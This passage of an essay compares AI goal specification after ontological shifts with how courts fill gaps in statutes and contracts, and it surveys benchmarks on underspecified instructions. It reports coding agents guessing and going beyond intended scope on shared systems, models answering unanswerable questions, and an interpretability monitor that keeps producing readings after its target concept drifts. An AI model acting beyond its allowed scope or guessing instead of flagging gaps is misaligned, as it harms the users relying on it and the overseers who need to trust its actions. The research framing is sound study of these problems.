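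Pointing works less well when a category splits. A natural diamond is about 99% carbon-12 and 1% carbon-13, so pointing to one doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. The designers can still decide such cases if they can say what they want the diamond for. If they need it to cut glass, the extra neutrons make no difference. Arbital compares the carbon-14 question to whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who had met only human beings and rocks would find "person" easy to apply. But chimpanzees have some of the mental abilities that made people matter and lack others, and there is no further purpose, like cutting glass, to settle how much weight each ability deserves.

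Sometimes a category turns out to refer to nothing. In the late eighteenth century, many chemists believed that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. An engineer of the time might have told a machine to let as little caloric as possible escape from a boiler. A literal machine that learned modern physics could then report perfect success, because caloric does not exist. The engineer was unlikely to foresee that this concept would fail, because people rarely write instructions in terms they believe to be empty. But the right interpretation of the instruction is easy to recover, because the engineer wanted to save fuel. There is no such interpretation when somebody valued the missing thing for its own sake, like a believer who has devoted his life to serving God and then loses his faith.

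A new model may also include a domain with no counterpart in the old one. Suppose a factory owner in 1890 wants a machine to keep a workshop safe and lists the dangers as unguarded blades, dust, smoke and fire. Radioactivity was discovered six years later. Every word on the list keeps its meaning, but a workshop full of radium would pass an inspection based on it. The owner could have added "and anything else that harms the workers", which would cover radium but would not specify how much radiation is too much.

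| What happens to the concept | Could designers foresee which concept would fail? | Could they foresee the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| It gains finer detail | Often | Often, by pointing at a sample |
| It splits | Sometimes | Only if their purpose settles the doubtful cases |
| It refers to nothing | Rarely, though rival theories give some warning | Only if they wanted the thing as a means to something else |
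| It was never there | No | Only in general terms, such as "avoid harm" |

In every row, designers can foresee that some shift will come. Arbital points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, so it would be rash to assume that today's physics is final. The tutorial describes ontology identification as a foreseeable difficulty, even though nobody foresees the changes it involves during development. Any designer who has read either article could therefore write a general clause about such changes.

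### Neither class contains the other

Engineers can foresee some ontological shifts completely, including the right way to handle them. Suppose a warehouse robot uses a map that divides the floor into one-metre squares, with its charger in square 47. The engineers plan to switch to ten-centimetre squares. Each old square will become a hundred new ones, and "return to square 47" will send the robot to the wrong place. This is an ontological shift because the robot's goal refers to things its new model does not contain. The engineers can fix the problem by writing a conversion table in an afternoon.

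De Blanc suggests doing this on a much larger scale. Before switching the agent on, the programmers would describe a family of possible ontologies and have a program translate the utility function into each one. The agent could then move between these ontologies without leaving a gap, and only an ontology outside the family would surprise the programmers.

Plenty of gaps also go unforeseen without any change of ontology. The wartime bomb next to the railway station, the vase in the robot's path, and the conflicts between values that Zhang and colleagues found in AI specifications all involve familiar things. But a specifier with unlimited time could have thought of these, and the argument concerns gaps that no amount of effort would reveal.

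The pet insurance example meets this stricter test. The owner could not have written a clause about balanoposthitis however long he thought, and nobody's concepts changed after he signed. Similarly, an AI system may have a concept on its first day of use that its designers lack, which leaves a gap even if the system's ontology never changes.

Some ontological shifts are therefore foreseeable, and some unforeseeable gaps involve no shift. A gap is unforeseeable when the right answer depends on a concept the specifier could not have had. An ontological shift can create such a gap, but the warehouse robot's shift did not.

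The claim that ontological shifts are gaps no specifier can anticipate is therefore too strong. It holds for many new domains and some splits, and even then the designers could have known that a shift might come, but not what the right answer would be.

### Agents that cannot change their ontology

One objection is that a well-specified agent never goes through an ontological shift. In the usual textbook design, the programmers describe a list of possible worlds, all in the same terms, and the agent gives each world a probability and a utility. New evidence moves probability from one world to another but never adds a world to the list, so the utility function covers everything the agent can believe. If an observation doesn't fit, the agent either explains it in the old terms or becomes confused.

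Arbital describes an agent of this kind called AIXI-atomic. It is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of what it senses. AIXI-atomic considers only worlds made of classical atoms, so when it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that it is looking at a simulation. It concludes that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is calculating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It then tries to maximise diamond in the nonexistent world outside this computer.

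Adding quantum worlds to the agent's list wouldn't be enough. As *ontology identification* explains, a utility function that finds no "carbon atoms" in those worlds may return zero for all of them. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it lives in a quantum world and assigns a 0.1% chance to being inside the simulation. It can build a factory that would make a million tons of diamond in the quantum world, or it can try to signal to whoever runs the simulation. If they exist, there is a one in a thousand chance that they will respond by making a gram of diamond.

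The factory has an expected score of zero, because diamond in the quantum world doesn't count. The signal has an expected score of a millionth of a gram. The agent therefore sends the signal, just as it would if it had assigned the quantum world zero probability.

The corridor agent shows what confusion might look like. Suppose its list contains only four-square corridors. It takes three steps right from the left end and expects to see the right end, but doesn't. If its model rules out failed steps, this observation had a probability of zero, and the rules of probability don't determine what the agent should believe next. If the model gives each step a 1% chance of failing, the agent will conclude that one of them failed, which had a probability of about 2% in its model. The same thing will happen on every trip, and the agent will keep concluding that a step failed, although ten such trips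 in a row are almost impossible in its model. It still gets to the right end, because it can recognise it.

The objection is correct about these agents, but their designers still face a gap. The designers wanted diamond in the real world. AIXI-atomic's utility function always returns a value, but that value no longer measures anything they cared about.

The objection applies only to designs in which programmers fix the vocabulary, such as a robot that tracks its position on a hand-drawn map or a planning program with a hand-written list of facts. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes agents that have utility functions but learn their own models. The utility function contains descriptions of objects, and the agent searches its model for structures that match them. If the agent finds none, it fails or keeps searching.

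Trained neural networks don't fit the textbook design either. Nobody gives them a list of possible worlds or writes a utility function in terms of their internal concepts. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs score well. The network's concepts form during this process, and more training can change them. The function that scores the outputs stays well defined throughout, much like a goal about thermometer readings. But whatever aims the network has learned are stored in the same parameters as its concepts, so a change in the concepts could also change the aims.

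Part of an AI system can still have a fixed ontology. For example, engineers might find that certain internal values in a network are high whenever it processes information about diamond, and build a monitor that reads them. After another round of training, those values may represent something else. If they do, the monitor will keep producing readings, and the readings alone won't show that they no longer track diamond.

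### When the instruction still gives an answer

Ayres and Gertner distinguished a contract that omits a matter from one that sets a fixed duty regardless of an event that should affect it. The baker's flour contract did not specify when to pay. The contract for a hundred pounds of peas was *insensitive* to the hurricane, because it required delivery next Tuesday whatever the weather.

When a contract is silent, a court can easily see the gap and looks for a default rule to fill it. An insensitive contract already seems to contain the answer, so a default applies only if someone persuades the court that the parties did not mean the duty to cover the event. A farmer who has lost his crop has a strong reason to argue this.

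An ontological shift can leave a goal silent or insensitive. The corridor agent's table is silent about square 5, so a program that looks up the value there will report an error. The table is insensitive at square 4, where it returns a 1 that made sense only in a shorter corridor. In the diamond example, the old utility function could behave in several ways:

| What the old goal returns after the shift | What the agent does | How the designers might notice |
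|---|---|---|
| An error, because nothing matches "carbon" | Stops or keeps searching | The agent stops making diamond |
| Zero for every likely world | Acts for the sake of very unlikely worlds | Its behaviour looks bizarre |
| A count that happens to include carbon-14 | Makes diamond much as before | They may never notice |

A rule such as "stop if your goal gives no answer" can work as an information-forcing default only in the first row, because in the other rows the goal gives an answer. The mildest distortion may last the longest, because the agent's behaviour looks normal.

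The farmer could go to court, but an AI system that follows an insensitive instruction usually has no opponent to point out the problem, so either the system or someone watching it closely has to detect the gap.

### Whether language models notice gaps

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to comparing silent and insensitive instructions. The researchers wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, then made versions in which the goal, the background information or a constraint was vague or missing. For example, one request named a file to work on but not what to produce from it, and another left out a ban on using certain information. Five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

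| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraint vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most runs with a missing goal ended without a finished task, in some cases because the agent stopped to ask a question. When a constraint was missing, the agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but they nearly always broke the constraint. They had not been told about it, so the 4.7% figure does not mean that they were disobedient. The more important finding is that they seldom asked whether there was a constraint.

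The agents received no replies to their questions. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to every question would have raised the share of runs that did both by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when a constraint was missing. Agents in one harness asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with about 10% in the others.

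Coding agents behave similarly. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested them on unclear instructions for managing software systems. They tended to act instead of asking, almost regardless of how much damage a mistake could do. On systems that many users share, they went beyond the intended scope in as many as 60–77% of cases. Most problems arose when the instruction left it unclear which resource to change.

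Newer models also struggle to know what to ask. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on web browser tasks. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who phrased the requests in their own words and sometimes left out requirements. With these users, average task completion fell from 69% to 44%. Only 24% of the 609 questions the agents asked concerned something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up the loss.

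*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also tests models, using a set of more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, much as an instruction about caloric does. The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, often answered anyway, and larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from.

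Language models differ widely in how well they spot nonsensical questions. Arena, a site that compares language models, reports results from a benchmark of 100 questions that use real technical terms in meaningless combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three judges, clearly rejected 91% of them, while GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and some older models only 2%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Arena concludes that developers can train this ability and that it does not simply come with model size.

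One reason for the failures is that models may detect a problem and carry on anyway. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, studied small and medium-sized models on questions with missing information. The models typically identified what was missing within the first quarter of their written reasoning, then kept trying to answer. People given a sample of the same questions were better at recognising which ones had no definite answer. Additional training improved the models' performance by an average of 14.7%.

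There are signs of the same thing inside the models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but their answers don't reflect the distinction. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal values, to decide when a model should ask for more information. The probe identified underspecified questions far more precisely than chance.

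Ordinary training encourages models to ignore such signals. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, even a 1% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to admit defeat rather than give a wrong answer. On problems from a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of attempts, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These problems all had answers, so the models were learning to recognise the limits of their own ability, not faults in the question.

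The tests of models on incomplete or meaningless requests all used gaps that the researchers could describe. They removed a dog's weight, left out a rule or combined familiar terms into nonsense. After an ontological shift, an instruction can have no such fault. A probe trained to detect missing information might well notice the gap when the corridor agent looks up square 5, but it would find nothing missing at square 4, where the table gives a definite answer.

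## Filling the gap with a best estimate

If the specifier could not have written the missing term, the interpreter can still try to work out what she would have wanted. However, the most likely answer is often a poor choice.

### Why the least likely reading can be the best

Suppose a statute requires factories to fit "adequate" dust filters, and a court has to decide how much dust an adequate filter must catch. A right-wing legislature would have said 70%, a moderate one 80% and a left-wing one 90%. In an example from his book, Elhauge gives the right-wing reading of a statute a 40% chance of matching the legislature's preference, the left-wing reading 35% and the moderate reading 25%. He argues the court should choose the moderate reading.

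His reason is that some mistakes are bigger than others. Suppose the legislature loses one point for each step between the reading it wanted and the reading it gets.

| The court chooses | Loss if the legislature wanted right-wing (40%) | Loss if it wanted moderate (25%) | Loss if it wanted left-wing (35%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
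| Left-wing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.05 |

The moderate reading is wrong three times in four, but never by more than one step.

Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, proved that the middle of three readings is best as long as neither extreme has a probability of 50% or more. For example, if there is a 40% chance that the legislature prefers the right-wing reading, a court that moves from that reading to the moderate one has a 40% chance of making the legislature one step worse off and a 60% chance of making it one step better off. Because the gain and the loss are the same size, only the odds matter, and the judge never has to measure anybody's dissatisfaction.

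The answer reverses once the probability of an extreme reading passes 50%. If the right-wing reading has a 52% chance of being correct, the moderate one 20% and the left-wing one 28%, choosing the right-wing reading has an expected loss of 0.76, compared with 0.80 for the moderate one.

The result can also reverse if a compromise is worth little to anyone. An 80% filter might cost nearly as much as a 90% one and protect workers hardly better than a 70% one. Suppose a legislature that wanted either extreme would lose 1.5 from the moderate reading instead of 1. With the original odds, the moderate reading's expected loss rises to 1.125, and the court should choose the right-wing reading, whose expected loss is 0.95. On the other hand, large mistakes might be disproportionately bad. If a two-step mistake causes a loss of 4, the moderate reading is better even when the right-wing one has a 52%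 chance of being correct, with an expected loss of 0.80 compared with 1.32.

In *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules*, her review of Elhauge's book, the law professor Elizabeth Garrett accepts the proof but finds "an air of unreality" in it, because courts can't estimate such probabilities precisely and people disagree about which reading is moderate. Elhauge agrees that judges rarely have percentages in mind. He offers the result as a rule of thumb that justifies courts in favouring a moderate reading when several are plausible.

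Garrett's doubt about the word "moderate" is more serious for gaps that nobody could have conceived of. Three levels of filtering can be ordered from weakest to strongest, so one of them is in the middle. When a concept splits or a new domain appears, the possible readings may have no such order, and so no middle one to choose.

### Whose preferences, and in what order

Elhauge would have courts apply four kinds of default rule to an unclear statute, in this order:

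1. **Current preferences.** If recent official action, such as an agency decision or a later statute, reliably shows what today's legislature would enact, the court follows that. (Elhauge argues that past legislatures would themselves have chosen this rule.)
2. **Enactors' preferences.** Otherwise the court estimates what the legislature that passed the statute would have wanted. It can use committee reports, debates on other bills and general political history.
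3. **Eliciting.** If neither set of preferences is clear and the conditions for an eliciting rule are met, the court uses one.
4. **Supplemental rules.** If the court can neither estimate nor elicit, it follows a smaller political unit, for instance by adopting state law. Failing that, it chooses the reading that judges think best, within limits set by common law and constitutional principles.

Eliciting comes after both kinds of estimate because an intentionally unwelcome reading is the law, and does harm, until the legislature replaces it, which may never happen. In the earlier example, reading B is more likely than reading A to lead to the right law in the end, but before any correction it is right only 45% of the time, against 55% for A. If corrections take three years, B is better overall only when the statute stays in force for more than about four years. A court that already has a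 reliable estimate has even less to gain from provoking a correction.

Legislatures also rarely correct courts. Garrett notes that Congress overrides only 6–8% of the Supreme Court's decisions on statutes. Elhauge infers that the Court usually estimates preferences correctly, and that Congress overrides most of the few rulings meant to provoke it. Garrett replies that Elhauge has no evidence for the assumptions behind this inference.

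### The same preferences in new circumstances

An unforeseen event may change the facts without changing what anybody wants. Elhauge holds the enactors' preferences fixed and asks which result would best satisfy them in the new circumstances.

Suppose the legislature that passed the filter statute in 1950 was willing to spend up to 1,000 per worker on cleaner air. At the time, an 80% filter cost 800 per worker and a 90% filter cost 3,000, so "adequate" would have meant 80%. If a 90% filter now costs 200, the same legislature would want 90%. The court can change the required percentage without claiming that "adequate" has changed its meaning or that the legislature has changed its mind. Elhauge would make an exception if the legislature left signs that it did not want courts to update the statute.

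This works because the legislature's trade-off between health and money already covers the new price. Suppose instead that a new kind of filter catches all the dust by releasing engineered microbes that then live harmlessly and permanently in the workers' lungs. The legislature's willingness to spend 1,000 per worker doesn't show whether it would have accepted the microbes, because its preferences never covered that kind of change.

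### Dynamic interpretation

The law professor William Eskridge would give courts more freedom. In *Congressional Polarization Due to Maximizing Political Satisfaction*, Droske (2008) quotes his view that courts should interpret statutes "in light of their present societal, political, and legal context", which Eskridge calls *dynamic interpretation*. A court using it could ask what society now thinks workers are owed, even if no legislature has acted on that opinion.

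Elhauge also lets the reading of an old statute change over time, but on narrower terms than Eskridge. He would let courts update a statute only where its meaning is unclear, and follow new preferences only if the current legislature could enact them and some official action has revealed them. Eskridge would sometimes let current values override a clear meaning. He also thinks courts should often depart from what the majority wants, for instance to protect a marginalised group. Elhauge objects that judges must then decide which groups have too little influence, and that politics exists to settle such questions.

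Legislators who expect courts to update a statute may also vote differently on it. Droske describes a model by Daniel Rodriguez and Barry Weingast in which seven legislators are arranged from left to right. The five on the left prefer a bill to the existing law, and five votes are enough to overcome a filibuster. If they expect courts to move the statute further left, the fifth legislator votes against the bill and it fails. Droske thinks Elhauge's narrower rule would cause the same problem, partly because judges would still decide when a statute is unclear.

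### Garrett's criticism

Garrett's main criticism of Elhauge is that "what the legislature would enact" may have no definite answer. Congress seldom votes on one policy at a time. Party leaders combine policies into packages, and whether a policy passes depends on the package, the committee that handles it and the rules for amending it. For example, both candidates in the 2008 presidential election had voted against bills to fund American troops in Iraq because of how each bill handled a timetable for withdrawal, even though funding the troops on its own would have been popular. Garrett concludes that the same Congress might be able to enact either of two conflicting policies, or neither.

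She considers the preferences of past legislatures easier to study. Each statute passed by one particular route, and an interpreter with the right tools can in principle find out what happened.

That is true of the questions the enactors settled. If they never considered a question, a court estimating their answer has to imagine a vote that never happened, as it does with the current Congress. Garrett discusses one such case, in which the Supreme Court decided in 2000 whether the Food and Drug Administration could regulate cigarettes under a statute more than sixty years old. When Congress passed the statute, the evidence that smoking was dangerous was much weaker. Garrett writes that it is unclear whether that Congress meant the agency to regulate products that seemed safe at the time and later proved harmful. To estimate its answer, a court would have to imagine the same legislators with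 sixty more years of medical research and guess what bargain they would have struck with the tobacco states.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposed a mechanical way for AI systems to make a best estimate. The procedure matches each state in the agent's new model with the old states that behave most like it, regardless of what the states are called, then gives the new state their utility.

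1. Describe both models in the same form. Each has a finite number of states. For every action, a table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Another table gives the probability of each observation in each state.
2. Propose a map from new states to old ones. It may be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another. Propose a second map in the opposite direction.
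3. Score the two maps. Translate a new state into the old model, take an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Compare the predicted observations too, then repeat all of this starting from the old model. The score is the sum of the differences. De Blanc measures them by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as one becomes a worse guide to the other.
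4. Keep adjusting the maps until no small change improves the score.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities in the map.

The new utility of new state *s* is the sum of φ(*o*|*s*) × *U*(*o*) over all old states *o*, where φ(*o*|*s*) is the probability that the map assigns to *o* when the agent is in *s*.

De Blanc tested the procedure on the corridor that turned out to have a fifth square.

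| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| New utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

New square 5 corresponds to old square 4 because the agent sees the right end from both and stays where it is if it tries to step right. Matching the squares by number would score badly, since the agent sees the right end from old square 4 but not from new square 4. The agent therefore goes to the end of the corridor.

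The example is easy because only the end square has value. Suppose the designers had wanted the agent on old square 2, which was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, square 2 is one step from the left end and square 3 is two steps from the right end. The map gives new square 2 a utility of 1 and new square 3 a utility of about 0.5, so the agent goes to square 2. This is a mistake if the designers chose the old square for its distance from the right end. The procedure can't detect the mistake because it uses only the structure of the two models, and neither model includes the designers' reason. The 0.5 comes from the symmetry of the corridor and doesn't mean that the designers half wanted the agent on square 3.

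De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It assumes the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths. The search for the best maps can also stop at a solution that isn't the best one. It found several different solutions from random starting points, and he reports the best of ten runs.

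He notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the two ends of the corridor. The procedure is least reliable for the middle square of the new corridor, the only square with no counterpart in the old model. Translating that square into the old model and back returns the same square only about 28% of the time.

### Making room for a new possibility

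A best estimate needs probabilities, and these have to change when somebody thinks of a new possibility. But Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise beliefs, can't assign a probability to a possibility that wasn't included from the start.

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases. A person who discovers a new possibility shifts some probability to it from the old ones, keeping the odds among the old ones the same. The name comes from the fact that this reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, in which a person who rules out one possibility scales up the rest in proportion.

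Suppose the court interpreting the filter statute discovers a fourth reading, one step beyond the right-wing one. If it gives this reading a probability of 20%, the right-wing reading falls from 40% to 32%, the left-wing one from 35% to 28%, and the moderate one from 25% to 20%. The odds between any two of the old readings stay the same.

The rule does not determine how much probability the new reading should get in the first place, and the court's decision may depend on it:

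| Probability of the new reading | Expected loss: moderate | Expected loss: right-wing | Expected loss: new reading | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.955 | 1.755 | Moderate |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.56 | Right-wing |
| 60% | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.78 | New reading |

The left-wing reading is never best, but any of the other three can be, and the court follows the rule perfectly in all three rows. The court also had to know that the new reading lay one step beyond the right-wing one. The rule doesn't supply that distance, and after an ontological shift the interpreter may have no way to judge how bad a mistake about the new possibility would be.

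It is also unclear whether the old odds should always stay the same. Suppose a family keeps getting headaches, and a visitor thinks the food and the stove are equally likely causes. She then learns that stoves can give off an odourless poisonous gas, so she should now suspect the stove more than the food. A defender of the rule could reply that "the stove gives off gas" is a separate new possibility, and that the old stove explanation, which involved smoke, is still as likely as the food. This saves the rule, but it requires the visitor to decide whether her old stove explanation already included gas.

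### When there may be no preference to estimate

These methods all assume that the specifier had a preference, even if she never expressed it. But she may have had no preference about something she could not conceive of. In that case, an interpreter who estimates one would be making it up and attributing it to her.

Elhauge grants part of this, writing that an ambiguity resulting from an unforeseen issue gives no sign that the enactors cared especially strongly about that issue. He argues that they would therefore lose little if courts followed somebody else's preferences. Garrett disagrees that ambiguities mostly concern marginal matters, since they often appear in the most controversial parts of major laws. An unforeseen issue can also turn out to be important to everyone, including people who would have cared a great deal if they had known about it.

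One could instead define the specifier's preference as whatever she would choose after someone explained the new possibility to her. But she might endorse either of two answers depending on the explanation, such as which comparison she heard first. Garrett's criticism of Elhauge is similar, since Congress might pass either of two conflicting policies depending on the legislative package.

A better reply is that people have reasons for their instructions, and these reasons can apply to things they never imagined. Suppose a town council in 1790 forbids anyone to leave a horse untied in the street. The councillors have no opinion about cars. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover cars, and if "horse" meant any form of transport, drivers would have to tie their cars to posts. But the councillors made the rule because they didn't want a loose horse to wander off and hurt somebody. A car left on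 a hill with its brake off could also roll away and hurt somebody, while a car with its brake on is much less likely to. An interpreter can therefore apply the rule to the first car and not the second.

Fallon (2016) supports a similar approach to statutes. In earlier work with Daniel Meltzer, he argued that courts should act as "junior partners" of Congress and read statutes so that they operate sensibly and justly in circumstances Congress probably did not foresee. Elhauge rejects the idea that judges are partners in making law, because it lets them add their own view of what is just. Judges don't need to add that view to apply the horse rule, since the council's reason settles both cases.

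The reasons behind a rule stop helping when one of its concepts combined two features that had always occurred together. California's 1975 parentage law let a woman prove that she was a child's mother with evidence that she had given birth to the child or with genetic evidence. Nobody had yet been born through in vitro fertilisation, so these were two ways of proving the same fact. In 1990, Anna Johnson gave birth to a child conceived from the egg and sperm of Crispina and Mark Calvert, who had hired her as a surrogate. Both women claimed to be the mother, and each had the proof that the law required.

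The legislators' purpose doesn't help much, because they wanted to give children equal rights whether or not their parents were married, and that is compatible with either reading. Their earlier cases don't help either, because the woman who gave birth had always been the genetic mother too. If an interpreter gives each reading a 50% chance and treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, both readings have the same expected loss. The 50% would reflect only the lack of any reason to favour one reading, so, like the utility of the corridor's middle square, it isn't evidence about what anybody wanted.

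When the case reached the Supreme Court of California as *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the court agreed that the statute supported both women's claims. It ruled for Crispina Calvert because she was the one who had intended to bring about the child's birth and raise it as her own, a test the statute did not contain. It declined to adopt the middle reading, which would have recognised two mothers. Justice Kennard dissented and would have decided according to the child's best interests.

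## Leaving the answer to someone who decides later

California's legislators had little reason in 1975 to ask whether a child's mother is the woman who gives birth or the woman who provided the egg. By 1990, when two women claimed the same child, any legislator could easily have understood the question. An interpreter who meets a gap like this can leave the answer to someone who has seen the case, rather than guess what the specifier would have said at the time.

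There are two ways to leave the answer to someone who decides later, and neither requires anyone to predict the gap. In *delegation*, the specifier names a decision-maker beforehand, such as an arbitrator or an agency. In *later elicitation*, the interpreter gives a ruling and the specifier replaces it if she dislikes it.

### Naming a decision-maker in advance

Stephan's *Bond v. United States and Information-Forcing Defaults* (2015) compares delegation with information-forcing defaults. If one party knows something at signing that the other doesn't, like the high-loss shipper in *Hadley*, an unwelcome default can get her to reveal it. But when the information doesn't exist yet and will emerge only as the parties work together, they can authorise a judge or arbitrator to complete the contract once the facts are known. Terms such as "best efforts" and "material adverse change" do this. For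 example, a merger agreement might let the buyer withdraw after a material adverse change in the other company's business, and a court would decide later whether a particular event qualified.

The parties could also wait and renegotiate, but this favours whichever has invested less. If a supplier has built a factory that can serve only one customer, the customer can demand a lower price whenever the contract needs changing. A supplier who expects this may not sign.

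A contract can use both methods, but on any single issue they work against each other. In the earlier example, a default that would cost the specifier 1,000 led her to pay 5 for a clause about an event with a 1% chance of happening. Suppose instead that the contract lets a judge fill its gaps, and she expects the judge's answer to cost her only 100 more than her own clause would. The clause now saves her only 1 in expectation, so she doesn't write it. If the event happens, the court may spend 2,000 finding out information she could have put in the contract for 5.

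Stephan points out that choosing a delegate weakens the incentive to disclose information now. This is a drawback when the specifier has information to disclose, but delegation does not reduce disclosure about an event nobody has conceived of.

The specifier still has to decide how much power to give the delegate. Stephan reports that contract theorists advise judges to keep closely to the parties' terms and not to assume a general power to rewrite the contract. This protects the parties from an adventurous judge, but it can leave no one with the authority to deal with a surprise. An arbitrator appointed to settle "disputes about price" may have no power to decide what happens when the goods give off a vapour that ruins the buyer's stock.

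### When the specifier can correct the ruling

Elhauge thinks a ruling can provoke a useful correction from a legislature but not from the parties to a contract. By the time a court interprets a contract, one side has acquired rights under it. If the court holds that the baker must pay on delivery, the mill has no reason to agree to a later date for that order. They can write a better term only in their next contract. A legislature can amend the statute after the ruling, and the amendment can overturn rights the ruling created.

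Legislatures are an exception to the claim that information-forcing defaults work only when someone anticipates the contingency. A legislature learns of the gap from the court's ruling, and the unwelcome result gives it a reason to respond. It doesn't need to have had the relevant concepts when it wrote the statute, as long as it has them when it reads the judgment.

In *Hamdan*, the Supreme Court held in 2006 that the military commissions set up to try Guantánamo detainees violated existing military law. The administration could use courts-martial instead or ask Congress for permission. Congress passed the Military Commissions Act within four months, which showed what trial rights it was willing to grant. Congress could have dealt with military commissions earlier, since they were not new, but this way of correcting the law would have worked the same if no one had foreseen them.

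A court could also ask the legislature to decide. Federal courts already send some questions of state law to state supreme courts, and Elhauge notes that a statute could let them send questions to the legislature too. The Supreme Court does something similar when it agrees to hear a case, because this alerts Congress to the issue. If Congress settles the matter before the Court rules, the Court usually dismisses the case. But the Court still needs a default rule for when Congress doesn't respond.

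### How often Congress replies

Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, looked for every statute in that period that changed the effect of a Supreme Court ruling on an earlier statute. They found 286 overrides, affecting 275 decisions. The busiest years were 1991 to 1999, when Congress overrode 86 decisions, averaging more than twenty per two-year term. The number fell sharply after 1998, though every Congress up to 2011 still overrode at least three.

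Congress usually overrode a ruling to update its policy, not to rebuke the court. These routine updates often had support from both parties and came years or decades after the ruling. They also declined the most.

There has been no sign of a recovery. Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) gives 2009 as the last year Congress passed a law directly in response to a Supreme Court ruling. That law was the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, on pay discrimination. Christiansen and Eskridge use a broader test and also count the Dodd–Frank financial reforms of 2010, because they incidentally changed the effect of an earlier ruling.

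These figures matter to a court considering whether to provoke Congress. In the earlier example, reading A of a statute had a 55% chance of matching the legislature's preference and reading B had a 45% chance. Even if the legislature never corrected a mistaken A, it would have to correct a mistaken B at least 18% of the time for B to be the better choice. Elhauge reports an overall rate of 6–8%, well below that threshold, but higher rates in some areas of law, so a court needs a particular reason to expect Congress to respond.

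Christiansen and Eskridge found that Congress is more likely to override a decision if the justices were closely divided, if they rejected a federal agency's reading, or if one of them invited Congress to respond. The losing side's political influence also seems to matter. Very few overrides helped prisoners or the poor, while many helped businesses, prosecutors and state governments. This fits Elhauge's view that courts should lean towards groups Congress tends to ignore, although the study shows correlations, not causes.

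Congress's first attempt at a correction may fail. In 1978, the Supreme Court stopped construction of a Tennessee dam to protect the snail darter, a small fish. Congress amended the Endangered Species Act that year, but the amendment did not save the dam, and Congress had to pass another law specifically for it. Courts can also overlook a correction. Judicature's *How Courts Do and Don’t Respond to Statutory Overrides* reports that courts often keep relying on precedents that Congress has overridden.

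### Following today's legislature

If Congress is unlikely to reply, a court can look for evidence of what today's Congress would want. Elhauge argues that even the legislators who passed the statute would choose this rule.

Suppose each Congress passes ten unclear statutes, and each statute leads to one dispute during that Congress and one during each of the next nine. During any Congress, courts decide 100 disputes, only ten of which concern that Congress's own statutes. If courts follow the enacting Congress, each Congress gets its way in ten disputes while it is in office and in ninety afterwards. If courts follow the sitting Congress, each gets its way in 100 disputes while it is in office and in none afterwards. The total is the same, but legislators who care more about results during their own term will prefer that courts follow the sitting Congress.

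Elhauge argues that legislators have no special stake in a point their own statute leaves unclear, though they might care more about the statutes they wrote themselves. His rule also helps with unforeseen contingencies because today's legislators have the relevant concepts. For example, they know what in vitro fertilisation is and may already have voted on something related to it.

Courts need reliable evidence of current preferences, and Elhauge thinks agency decisions often provide it. Agencies answer to elected politicians, so their readings of a statute tend to be close to what today's legislature would enact. He uses this to explain *Chevron* deference, a doctrine named after a 1984 case, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. It also explains some exceptions. When the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes, the Court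 refused to defer, and on Elhauge's account this was because Congress plainly would not have enacted the agency's position. (Congress gave the agency that authority in 2009, nine years after the ruling.)

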